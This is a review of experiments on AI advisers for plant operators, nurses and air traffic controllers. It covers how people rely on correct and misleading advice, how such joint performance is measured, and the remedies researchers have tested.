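All participants had an alarm list and on-screen procedures. One group also had a box that showed advice from an AI system. The first part of this system was a dynamic influence diagram, a network that links possible faults, instrument readings and actions by probabilities and updates them at each time step. Its developers built it from expert knowledge and the plant's physical equations. The diagram estimates from the readings how likely each fault is, then gives every possible action an expected utility:

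EU(*a*) = Σ U(*a*, *h*) × P(*h* | readings).

Here *h* runs over the possible faults, and U(*a*, *h*) is the value of taking action *a* if *h* is the real fault. In an invented example, the tank pressure is falling, with an 80 per cent chance that the controller has failed and a 20 per cent chance that the nitrogen supply has. Setting the flow by hand is worth 100 points if the controller has failed and 20 if the supply has, so it scores 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84. Switching to the backup is worth 60 and 100 points in the same two cases and scores 68, so the system would recommend setting the flow by hand.

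The advice box then showed only the procedure steps that applied. Some steps require the operator to set a control to a particular number, but the diagram divides continuous quantities into intervals and can only give a range. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, supplied the exact number. Training penalised this model every time the process deviated from its target values, so the model learned settings that bring the process back to them. The system displayed the number if it fell within the diagram's range and otherwise showed only the range.

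This is a sensible precaution, because people can inspect the diagram much more easily than the learned model. It would catch a number far outside the expected range, but it wouldn't help if the diagnosis from the diagram were wrong, since the range would then apply to the wrong fault.

### Faster responses, but no clear drop in failures

Abbas and colleagues reported that the group with advice reacted and recovered sooner, followed the procedures more accurately and saw fewer alarms. Eye tracking showed that these participants looked mainly at the advice box and less at the full procedure. The two groups were about equally successful at recovering the plant, and their mistakes had similar consequences.

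The paper contradicts itself on two important points. Its results give the group with advice a lower score for overall performance, but its discussion reports that this group performed better. The lower score is odd because the score used classes based on recovery time, and the group with advice recovered faster. One possible explanation is that a higher number stood for a worse class. The results and discussion also report lower situation awareness with advice, while the abstract and conclusion report an increase. The group sizes don't add up either, since 23 people without advice and 25 with it make 48 participants, not 47.

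The analysis was exploratory. The researchers rescaled each measure, averaged it over the three faults to get one score per person, and compared the groups on a chart without significance tests. Averaging can hide a benefit in two faults and a loss in the third. They also looked for pairs of measures with a correlation above 0.4. In a group of 25 people, two unrelated measures will have a correlation that strong, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. Thirty measures form 435 pairs, so around twenty would pass the threshold by chance. These results can help researchers decide what to test next, but they can't establish that advice raises or lowers awareness.

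Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, kept the three faults separate and used significance tests. They compared four groups, with usable data from 87 of 92 people. The first group had a basic control room. The second also had a system that filtered out minor alarms, the third had on-screen procedures in place of paper, and the fourth had the AI advice as well. Comparing the third and fourth groups therefore isolates the effect of the advice box.

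For both tank faults, participants with advice reacted and recovered much sooner and saw fewer alarms. In the second fault they also kept the plant in a safer condition. In the alarm flood they acknowledged more alarms, but no other difference was significant. The outright failure rate did not differ significantly in any of the three faults. Almost everyone succeeded in the first fault, so advice could hardly have reduced failures there, and with 21 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in the other two.

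The advice box showed the likely cause before the first alarm sounded, which makes the gain in speed harder to interpret. Some of the gain may have come from the early warning and some from the shorter procedure, and a conventional early alarm might have had part of the same effect. The accuracy results are also unclear. Both papers define accuracy as the squared distance between the participant's setting and the procedure's, so a higher value should be worse, yet both treat it as better. Amazu and colleagues also replaced six missing values with zero, which would be a perfect score under that definition.

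They then estimated each group's chance of success by fitting a Bayesian network, which represents how the measures depend on one another, and a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the measures into a probability.

| Support | Second fault, network | Second fault, regression | Alarm flood, network | Alarm flood, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control room | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
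| Filtered alarms, paper procedures | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Filtered alarms, on-screen procedures | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| The same with AI advice | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

The models' results agree for the second fault, but their rankings of the groups differ for the flood. The network gives the best chance to the second group, which had filtered alarms and paper procedures, while the regression gives it to people with AI advice. However, the regression treats the group's number, from one to four, as a quantity with a single weight. This assumes that each addition to the control room changes the odds in the same direction, so the regression could hardly have ranked the second group best. Its ranking is therefore not good evidence that the advice helped in the flood.

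Filtering the alarms may have been the most useful change for the hardest fault. Failures in the flood were significantly less common in the second group than in the first (p = 0.034), but this was one of 31 tests on the same two groups, so the result needs repeating. Still, it is a reason to compare an AI adviser with cheaper improvements as well as with an unimproved control room.

### Predicting an operator's mistakes

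Amazu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether they could tell from a plant's ordinary logs that an operator was about to fail, without eye trackers or other sensors on the body. Their network classified 89.5 per cent of runs correctly, whereas a rule that always predicted success would have been right about 72 per cent of the time. The network identified about 18 of every 23 failures. The number of alarms was the best predictor, followed by which fault the person faced. How quickly people first reacted did not help the model predict the outcome.

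These figures come from totals over whole runs, and a person who is losing control of a reactor sets off more alarms. In the third fault, failure meant reaching a particular high-temperature alarm. The model may therefore have detected failures that had already happened. A useful warning would have to use only data from the first few minutes.

Abbas and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a sequence of observations, to detect when an operator was heading for failure. It reached 95.8 per cent accuracy in the alarm flood, and their plots show that it predicted some failures well in advance. They suggested that such a model could prompt the operator, offer to automate part of the recovery, or alert a supervisor to the operator's state, though they recognised that the last option raises ethical questions.

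Neither team showed a prediction to a participant during a run. Both tested their software on recordings, which can show whether a warning would be correct but not whether people would act on it or find it distracting. Abbas and colleagues describe an emergency support system by Kang and Lee that has the same limit. It cut the number of tasks by 95 per cent in scenario tests, but its developers acknowledged that they still had to verify its effectiveness rigorously. Abbas and colleagues also interviewed control-room operators and industry experts about how plants might use their own system. Such interviews can identify impractical ideas and confusing displays early, but an expert who likes an interface may still use it badly during an upset.

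### Computer advice in nuclear simulators

An earlier nuclear experiment, by Hsieh and colleagues in 2012, had a more clearly positive result. It tested a system that helps operators identify which abnormal operating procedure fits the plant's condition. According to Abbas and colleagues, the participants were 32 graduate students who had backgrounds similar to those of new operators and had passed qualification tests. The system reduced errors and decision time by 25 per cent each and raised decision accuracy by 18 per cent. The students also reported less mental workload. Without the starting error rate, these percentages do not show how many wrong choices the system prevented. The task also suits computer advice particularly well, because the operator has to find the right answer on an existing list.

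*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a 2025 report by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), summarises several other nuclear studies in which the benefits of automation depended on the task. Jou and colleagues found that automation reduced workload during a reactor shutdown but not when operators reset alarms. Huang and colleagues found that automatic alarm reset was faster and took less effort, but experienced operators preferred to reset alarms by hand. Qing and colleagues found that, compared with paper procedures, more automated ones reduced workload but also reduced situation awareness.

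Another of these studies, by Skraaning, Eitrheim and Lau, compared a control-room interface that showed what the automation was doing with one that did not. The more transparent interface improved operators' awareness and trust but had no effect on overall performance, and operators became worse at detecting disturbances. Watching the automation may have taken their attention away from the plant.

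In each of two experiments by Watkins and colleagues, a student played one reactor operator in a crew of three, and researchers following a script played the other two. The crew worked through an emergency procedure for the loss of all alternating-current power, which normally runs pumps and other large equipment. A computerised procedure showed each step and assessed whether the plant met it. The researchers scripted these assessments and made about one in ten wrong, so the experiments test how people work with computer advice, not how well any AI system performs.

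In the first experiment, 45 students used the procedure in two ways. Under management by consent, the procedure did not continue until the student approved or rejected the computer's assessment. Under management by exception, it continued unless the student intervened within a set time. Students responded faster under management by exception but rated their workload higher. Their average rating for time pressure, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 28, compared with 19 under management by consent. Watkins and colleagues suggested that keeping track of the time left to object added to the workload. Requiring fewer approvals from operators may therefore free less attention than designers expect.

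The second experiment used management by consent throughout. Its 31 students also had to watch twelve gauges and tap any that fell below 20 per cent. They reported very low workload and did most of the main procedure well, but acknowledged only about 60 per cent of the low readings. People planning small reactors often assume that automation will leave operators with enough spare attention to watch several units. These students seemed to have plenty of spare attention but still failed to acknowledge many of the low readings.

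None of the advisers in these experiments was a language model. Systems such as Argonne's PRO-AID turn a diagnosis into a written explanation, so experiments with people could also test whether operators notice when the explanation does not match the diagnosis.

### Why measures of awareness and workload disagree

Researchers can't observe situation awareness directly. In one common method, which Endsley developed, they freeze the simulator, blank the screens and ask participants what the plant was doing. They can mark the answers right or wrong, but the freeze interrupts the work. In another method, called SPAM, they question participants while the participants continue to work with the displays in view. In a third, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants rate after the run how demanding the situation was, how much attention they had available and how well they understood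 the situation.

The usual SART score is

understanding − (demand − supply),

where supply means the attention available. Someone whose task becomes easier can therefore score higher without knowing any more about the plant. People may also judge their awareness by how the run turned out. When Amazu and colleagues added questionnaire results to their regression, SART became the strongest predictor of failure, but participants filled in the questionnaire after they had succeeded or failed.

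These problems make it difficult to interpret the drop in awareness that Abbas and colleagues measured. Their paper gives the SART formula as demand minus supply, so a lower score would mean an easier situation. If they calculated it that way, the lower score with advice is weak evidence of what participants knew. Participants' SPAM scores fell too, which is harder to dismiss. However, people who saw more alarms tended to have higher SPAM scores, so those scores may partly have reflected how busy they were.

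Workload is just as hard to measure. In the most widely used questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, people give six ratings after the task: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the Instantaneous Self-Assessment, they give one rating from 1 to 5 during the task. Researchers can also record heart rhythm, electrical activity in the brain and blood oxygen levels at the front of the brain. Less directly, they can add a second task, such as watching gauges, on the assumption that people do it worse when the main task leaves them less capacity.

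Watkins and colleagues used all of these, and the results diverged widely for detection tasks, in which the student watched one instrument for several minutes and reported any important change. In the first experiment, students rated detection as the most demanding task under management by consent and the least demanding under management by exception. All the average ratings were between 1.2 and 1.8 out of 5, so the workloads being compared were all light. Students were slowest on detection tasks in the first experiment and least accurate on them in the second. Some brain signals suggested that they were less alert during detection than during other tasks.

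Watkins and colleagues explained the pattern as a loss of vigilance. Watching a steady gauge feels easy and lowers alertness, but it still requires continuous attention, so a person can report little effort while missing things. This fits Bainbridge's account of monitoring. The physiological evidence for this explanation is weaker than the behavioural evidence, because oxygen levels showed no effect in the first experiment, and speech, movement and posture can disturb the brain and heart signals. If an operator reports low workload on a questionnaire but is missing gauges, a safety assessment should give more weight to the missed gauges.

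Watkins and colleagues' measure of reliance on automation during checking is closer to a measure of accuracy. They reported that students depended on the automation in 94 per cent of checking steps and 47 per cent of detection steps. For checking, however, their formula counts both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, so a student who caught every error would score 100 per cent. The figures therefore do not show that students trusted the automation more for checking than for detection.

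### What students can and cannot show about licensed crews

Most participants in these experiments were students. Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, explain that researchers struggle to get access to trained operators and that small samples make it hard to draw substantial conclusions. Even the second NRC experiment, with 31 students, had only a 38 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized correlation, such as one between trust and performance. It had a 77 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between two conditions.

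The NRC's researchers simplified the control panel for students, cutting the number of controls by 43 per cent to make the difficulty comparable with what an operator experiences. They chose tasks that require people to follow rules, such as finding a control, reading an instrument or opening a valve. Former operators then showed workload responses broadly similar to the students'. An NRC re-analysis of several of these experiments found that both groups rated their workload lower than physiological measures suggested, and that both had to make repeated attempts to carry out some actions.

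This supports using students to study how much effort it takes to follow a procedure or use a display, but not to study diagnosis, because a licensed operator knows how the plant behaves and may recognise that the advice makes no physical sense. For familiar faults, advice probably helps a beginner more than an expert, because it supplies knowledge the expert already has. Student experiments may therefore overstate how much AI advice helps a licensed crew.

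The two papers on the formaldehyde experiment describe its participants differently. Abbas and colleagues call them non-expert students with limited knowledge of chemical engineering, while Amazu and colleagues describe junior process engineers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff who knew the process. This difference matters because a person's prior knowledge presumably affects how much they gain from a shortened procedure.

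Students are also poor substitutes for operators in studies of trust. In the NRC experiments, students trusted the automation only moderately although it was right about nine times out of ten, perhaps because it was new to them. An operator who has used a system for years without trouble may trust it far more. Watkins and colleagues acknowledged that a single session shows only how trust begins, and that scripted teammates cannot reproduce the way a real crew works together. They also argued, reasonably, for using novices because nobody will have long experience of a new reactor design when it first starts up. But its first operators will usually know more about reactors than a student does after a slide presentation and a practice session.

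## Experiments in which the AI's advice is sometimes wrong

An advisory system that speeds up responses to most faults can still make a plant less safe if operators follow it the few times it is wrong. To measure that risk, researchers have to control when the advice fails. Most such experiments come from medicine, where staff, like plant operators, judge a changing condition from instruments, or from online studies with volunteers.

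### Nurses and a misleading risk score

In June 2025 Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University published one of the largest of these experiments. According to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses took part. Each worked through ten historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. In some cases the display showed only the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. In others an AI system added a percentage for how likely the patient was to need emergency care, annotations marking the relevant data, or both.

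Participants did well if they gave high ratings to the emergency patients and low ratings to the rest. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by the three researchers, reports that participants performed 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate (the university's announcement says 50 to 60 per cent). When the predictions were most misleading, they performed 96 to 120 per cent worse.

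A loss can exceed 100 per cent because the researchers expressed each change as a percentage of how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases without AI. Suppose that, without AI, people give emergencies an average concern rating of 7 and stable patients a 4, a difference of 3 points. A 60 per cent gain widens the difference to 4.8 points. A 100 per cent loss removes it, and after a 120 per cent loss people rate stable patients 0.6 points higher than emergencies.

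Adding the annotations to the prediction did not significantly change the results, even when the marked data contradicted the prediction. Annotations alone improved judgement when they were good and impaired it when they were bad, as predictions did, but their effect was weaker. Rayo said the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had.

Some cases that the algorithm struggled with were easy for participants working alone, but participants got them wrong when shown a misleading prediction. Being able to do the task unaided is therefore weak evidence that someone can correct an adviser. The researchers' follow-up analyses suggested that participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, and the researchers rejected the idea that people had made too little effort or deliberately left the decision to the AI. Deliberate reliance is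 hard to rule out from ratings, since a person who consciously gave weight to a usually helpful prediction would produce a similar pattern.

The task also ended with the rating. The patients were historical cases who could not respond to treatment, so participants never saw later evidence that might have exposed a mistake. The study included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to show how much professional experience would have helped.

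### Testing people and AI together

The gains and losses above describe the best and worst predictions, and an average over all cases would hide them. If every prediction either improved performance by 60 per cent or worsened it by 108 per cent, the AI system would still improve average performance as long as it misled people in less than about a third of cases. A hospital that looked only at the average could approve a system that regularly made its nurses miss emergencies.

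Morey, Rayo and Woods designed the experiment around joint activity testing, a method their laboratory has developed since 2020. Evaluators choose cases that vary in difficulty and in how well the AI system handles them. People then work through the cases with and without the system, and the evaluators plot joint performance against the level of challenge. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page for potential licensees, uses "brittleness" to mean a collapse in performance in critical scenarios.

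A plant could apply the method to an AI adviser that identifies which steam generator is leaking. The easiest runs would have a large leak and correct advice. Later runs might have a small leak and a vague diagnosis. In the hardest, a drifting radiation monitor might lead the adviser to name the wrong generator. The evaluators would assess crews separately at each level, because success in the easy runs cannot make up for isolating the wrong generator in the hard ones.

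Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) sets out two minimum requirements: evaluators should test people and AI together, and they should do so both when the AI performs well and when it performs poorly. In their own article, the researchers added that developers cannot make a system safe just by patching the failures that tests reveal, because every test misses some failures and a patch can introduce others. They wanted evaluations to focus on helping people recognise and recover from errors nobody predicted.

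This advice is hard to reconcile with the licensing page's claim that the method supports predictions beyond the conditions tested. That claim is especially doubtful for learned models because their output can change abruptly. Evaluators also have to know where the adviser fails before they can include those cases. They can script wrong advice instead, though a scripted error may be easier or harder to spot than the model's real errors. The method also takes time and expertise. Most of the laboratory's projects have had 20 to 30 participants, which is closer to what a plant could manage than 462.

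### What pooled experiments show

The result of a single experiment depends heavily on the cases its designers choose, so researchers also pool results from many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations of the individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

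People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). The average loss was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) when people chose from a fixed set of options, as an operator does when choosing between diagnoses.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their analysis in October 2026. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) used AI agents to find, screen and analyse experiments on generative AI, which produces text or other content. In the latest run, which covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, people and AI together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 results included the AI working alone, so the second comparison uses a small part of the data. The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage and a second AI agent checked more, but some extracted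 figures may still be wrong. The results are similar to those of the 2024 analysis, which is reassuring because the two cover almost entirely different studies.

A manager deciding whether to give an existing crew an AI adviser needs to know how the crew performs with and without it. A designer deciding whether a person should be able to overrule an automatic function also needs to know how the function would perform without that person. The average results for these comparisons are not enough to make either decision, because results varied greatly between experiments and few experiments involved anything like a control room.

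Much of the variation in the 2024 analysis depended on whether people or the AI system were better at the task. The combination outperformed both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One experiment in the analysis used the same interface and AI accuracy for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

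If that holds for operators, a crew that knows its plant well should gain more from an AI adviser than a crew that depends on the adviser. The 2026 analysis makes this less certain, because combinations of people and AI clearly beat people alone when the AI was stronger, but not when the people were. Which of the two is stronger can also change between common and unfamiliar faults, and the operators may not know which kind they are facing.

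Dividing the task might avoid some of the problem. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task had better results on both comparisons, but other differences between the experiments could explain this. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average benefit was not statistically significant.

Older research on automation looked more directly at what happens when the machine fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) summarised their 2014 analysis of 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation (DOA). More automation went with better routine performance and less workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and worse performance when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall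 harder. Degree of automation had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after a failure.

The loss appeared steepest where automation moved from interpreting information to choosing an action, and so from an informative system to an advisory one. Six of the experiments covered this step, but only two of them measured how people coped with a failure. Designers therefore have reason to be cautious about adding recommendations to a diagnostic display, but the evidence is too limited to treat this pattern as a rule.

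### Remedies for following bad advice

People should follow good advice and reject bad advice, so a remedy has to affect the two differently. Suppose operators follow 60 per cent of good advice and 40 per cent of bad advice, a ratio of 1.5. A remedy that cuts these figures to 45 and 30 per cent makes operators more cautious but no better at distinguishing good advice from bad, because the ratio is still 1.5. The extra caution may still be worthwhile in a plant if acting on bad advice does far more damage than ignoring good advice.

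Researchers have studied explanations more than any other remedy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time. The system assessed each car's photographs and specifications separately, then combined the two assessments into one piece of advice. Some participants also saw written explanations, some saw the two assessments, and some saw both.

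| Change to the display | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations added | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Separate assessments shown | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |
| Separate assessments shown, both agreeing | 70.8% → 80.0% | 37.5% → 25.0% |
| Separate assessments shown, disagreeing | 68.8% → 69.4% | 46.2% → 46.7% |

Explanations made people follow correct advice more often but had no significant effect on how often they caught errors. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, largely because the system was right three times out of four, so following its advice was usually the right choice. Showing the separate assessments made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect advice. If the effects stayed the size shown in the table, that display would start to lower accuracy if the system were right less than about 55 per cent of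 the time, as might happen during an unfamiliar fault.

People also took agreement between the two assessments as confirmation of the advice, although the researchers had set the system to be right 75 per cent of the time whether the assessments agreed or not. The advice was wrong for only eight of the cars with agreeing assessments, so the exact size of the drop in overrides is uncertain. The same problem could easily arise in a control room that shows operators two diagnoses from the same model or the same sensors.

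Pooled results on explanations conflict. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect, while the 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI systems that gave explanations. What an explanation contains may matter more than whether one is given. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. An explanation that names the instrument behind a diagnosis lets an operator check that instrument, while a fluent account of the fault may only make the diagnosis more persuasive.

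Displaying the system's confidence could draw attention to doubtful advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a version of this with 400 online volunteers, who answered a logic question from a law-school entrance test or estimated how many objects there were, then saw advice from a language model and answered again. The researchers made half of the advice bad. For one group, they highlighted the words the model had given a low probability. On the logic questions, this group rejected bad advice significantly more often but also tended to reject more good advice. On the estimates, neither highlighting nor any other remedy in the experiment helped people tell good advice from bad.

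The 2024 pooled analysis likewise found no significant benefit from displaying the AI's confidence. Mishra and colleagues cite other experiments in which people did better after seeing how likely the advice was to be correct, so displaying confidence may help if the figure stays accurate in unfamiliar conditions. Operators' own confidence is not a dependable substitute. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians were right 62.5 per cent of the time when an AI system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0 per cent when it did not, but their confidence did not vary with the system's accuracy.

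Asking people for their own judgement before they see the advice has better support. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews such measures and lists "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, among the few with positive results. Cognitive forcing takes effort, and Choudhuri and colleagues note that people like a tool less when it makes them think independently first.

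People who answer before seeing the AI's advice still make many mistakes in deciding when to follow it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, all participants answered first. Their accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36.0 to 46.1 per cent after they saw the advice, but it would have reached 62.1 per cent if they had chosen the right answer whenever they or the model had it. The experiment had no group that saw the advice from the start, so it did not measure how much answering first helped. One group received only the model's reasoning and had to work out the recommended answer themselves. They rejected more bad advice, but on the estimates, by one measure, they also rejected more good advice.

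In a control room, the main drawback of having the crew make its own diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice is delay. The advice in the formaldehyde experiment appeared before the first alarm, and the crew would lose some of that extra time. A plant might limit the loss by showing the advice immediately to the engineer who gives the crew a second opinion, and to the operators only once they have named a likely cause. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement with a crew.

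Evidence from process control directly supports training operators with deliberate AI failures, but it is limited. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that those who experienced rare failures of a diagnostic aid during training later checked its recommendations more thoroughly. None of the 18 experiments in Wickens and colleagues' pooled analysis used this kind of training. Such training matters most for reliable systems. If an AI system's advice is wrong once in 1,000 uses and an operator consults it twice a week, the operator will see an error about once in ten years, so the simulator is the only place to practise catching one. But the training could make operators less willing to follow good advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found cases in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw errors, even though the system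 was performing as well as expected. Instructors would have to show operators how rare the failures are as well as what they look like.

Another group in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* saw a standard warning to verify the advice because the model might lack information. On the logic questions, this was the only remedy that significantly improved the ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed, and it did not reduce the use of good advice. It had no such effect on the estimates. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites what seems to be the same experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more than behaviour, which fits the estimates but not the logic questions. Each volunteer answered only two questions. An operator who sees the same warning on every shift will probably stop reading it, a concern the experimenters also raised.

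### From volunteers and clinicians to licensed crews

Experience reduces people's tendency to follow bad advice but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a second review, also found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. There is therefore reason to expect a smaller effect among licensed operators than in the nurse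 study, but a plant should not assume there will be none.

Some errors that follow wrong AI advice would have happened anyway, because cases that are hard for an AI system are often hard for people too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* accounted for this by also generating suggestions for an unassisted group of physicians, without showing them. Where the suggestion was wrong, 56.9 per cent of physicians who saw it gave a matching diagnosis, as did 40.4 per cent of those who did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Plant staff testing an AI adviser need a similar comparison, or they will blame the advice for errors that crews make without it.

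Experts may also reject advice that would have helped. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though they trusted them less on average. It contrasts this with an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind. Operators with years of experience at one plant may respond more like the dermatologists, at least when a system is new.

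The AI's advice in these experiments was also wrong far more often than would be acceptable in a plant: in a quarter of the used-car cases, 30 per cent of the later mammograms and half of the logic questions. If rarer errors are harder to catch, as theory predicts, operators would miss a larger share of them than the participants did.

Crews have protections that the volunteers lacked. An operator who acts on a wrong diagnosis can see that the plant is not responding as expected, and symptom-based emergency procedures do not depend on the diagnosis being right. Colleagues can also object, but their objections are most useful if they have other information, because four people reading the same red bar may simply agree with it. Little is known from research about whether colleagues tend to object or agree. Michigan Engineering's *A common language to describe and assess human-agent teams* (2025)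 reports on 103 test set-ups for people working with artificial agents. More than half had one person and one agent, and only eight had several people and several agents.

The closest test with operators of licensed-level expertise did not settle the main question. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the lumberjack effect among expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator, a replica of a complete control room. The operators used a computerised procedure system with no automation or one of three degrees of it. More automation did not impair their response when a valve failed to close, and their measured awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems. They argue elsewhere that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones,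 which would make laboratory results a poor basis for predicting how operators perform in them.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the valve had failed while the procedure system kept working. A working support system might well help a crew handle a failed valve, but the experiment did not show how the crew would cope if the support system itself failed. They also objected that the experiment had only eight crews in each condition, did not measure routine performance, and measured awareness by asking operators which readings were important instead of what the readings were. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt further out of the loop with more automation. These are strong objections to using the experiment as evidence that expert crews are immune, but they do not show that the laboratory results apply to such crews.

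A better test would give licensed crews an adviser that is usually right, make it fail without warning, and compare these crews with others who face the same fault unaided. Crews already practise faults in simulators in training, and the NRC collects data from these sessions in a database called SACADA, alongside controlled experiments with licensed operators at the Halden Reactor Project. Adding wrong advice to a few training scenarios each year would slowly build up evidence from the people whose behaviour a safety assessment has to predict.

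## Trials with air traffic controllers and power grid operators

Researchers have tested advisory software with working air traffic controllers and power grid operators, who know their jobs far better than the students who take part in most plant simulator studies. Most of these trials measured how well the software worked alone or whether professionals would use its advice, so they provide much less evidence about what happens when the advice is wrong.

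### Software agents take a trainee controller's examination

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave two software agents the simulator examinations that trainee controllers take at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider. The examinations are part of a five-month course in which new trainees learn to control a fictional airspace called Medway. The researchers rebuilt the exercises for the agents in BluebirdDT, a simulation of British airspace.

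Each agent controlled the traffic alone in three 30-minute runs. Instructors watched, graded each area of competence on a four-point scale and wrote down their reasons. A separate assessor then read the reports and judged each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass.

One agent, Hawk, follows rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. The other, Falcon, uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of flight plans and keeps the better ones. The researchers tested both agents in January 2025 and a revised version of Hawk in August.

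| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Controlling means giving aircraft effective instructions, and coordination means handing them to the next sector as agreed. In January Hawk sent three aircraft out of its sector at the wrong height, and the assessor found its plans short-sighted. Its developers then changed its rules to detect conflicts earlier and prioritise exit heights. In August every aircraft left at the agreed height. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three examination exercises, so some of the improvement may come from feedback on those same exercises.

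Hawk failed in safety even though, according to the assessor's comments, it kept aircraft separated throughout. The assessor also listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. Falcon failed in safety too, although it had no losses of separation.

Trainees on this course must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. They must also ensure separation, which means giving instructions that will keep the aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. Suppose one aircraft is cruising at 30,000 feet and the pilot of another, on a crossing track, asks to climb from 24,000 to 34,000 feet. A controller could clear the whole climb, expecting the second aircraft to be well above the first before their paths cross. That will usually work, but if the aircraft climbs slowly and the controller cannot reach the pilot, the two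 may come too close. If the controller clears the climb only to 29,000 feet until the aircraft have passed each other, they will stay at least 1,000 feet apart even if the radio fails.

A test that counted only losses of separation would have given both agents a perfect safety record, but it would have been a weak test. An agent that lost separation at random twice an hour on average, a disastrous rate in service, would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through 90 minutes without a loss. Instructors who judge an agent's method can find a dangerous habit long before it causes an accident. The same should apply to an AI adviser in a plant, where a few good outcomes in a simulator may hide advice that left no margin for a slow valve or a missed message.

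Developers can build this standard into the software. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a rules-based agent that simulates every plan before using it. The simulation varies the wind and the pilots' response times, and includes a case in which an aircraft receives no instructions for 15 minutes. Mallard is designed to accept a plan only if all the aircraft stay apart in every case. So far it has resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios where aircraft follow fixed lanes, and British controllers have reviewed its behaviour in early walkthroughs. A similar check could in principle screen a learned model's output, although its reliability would depend on how well the simulation represented real aircraft.

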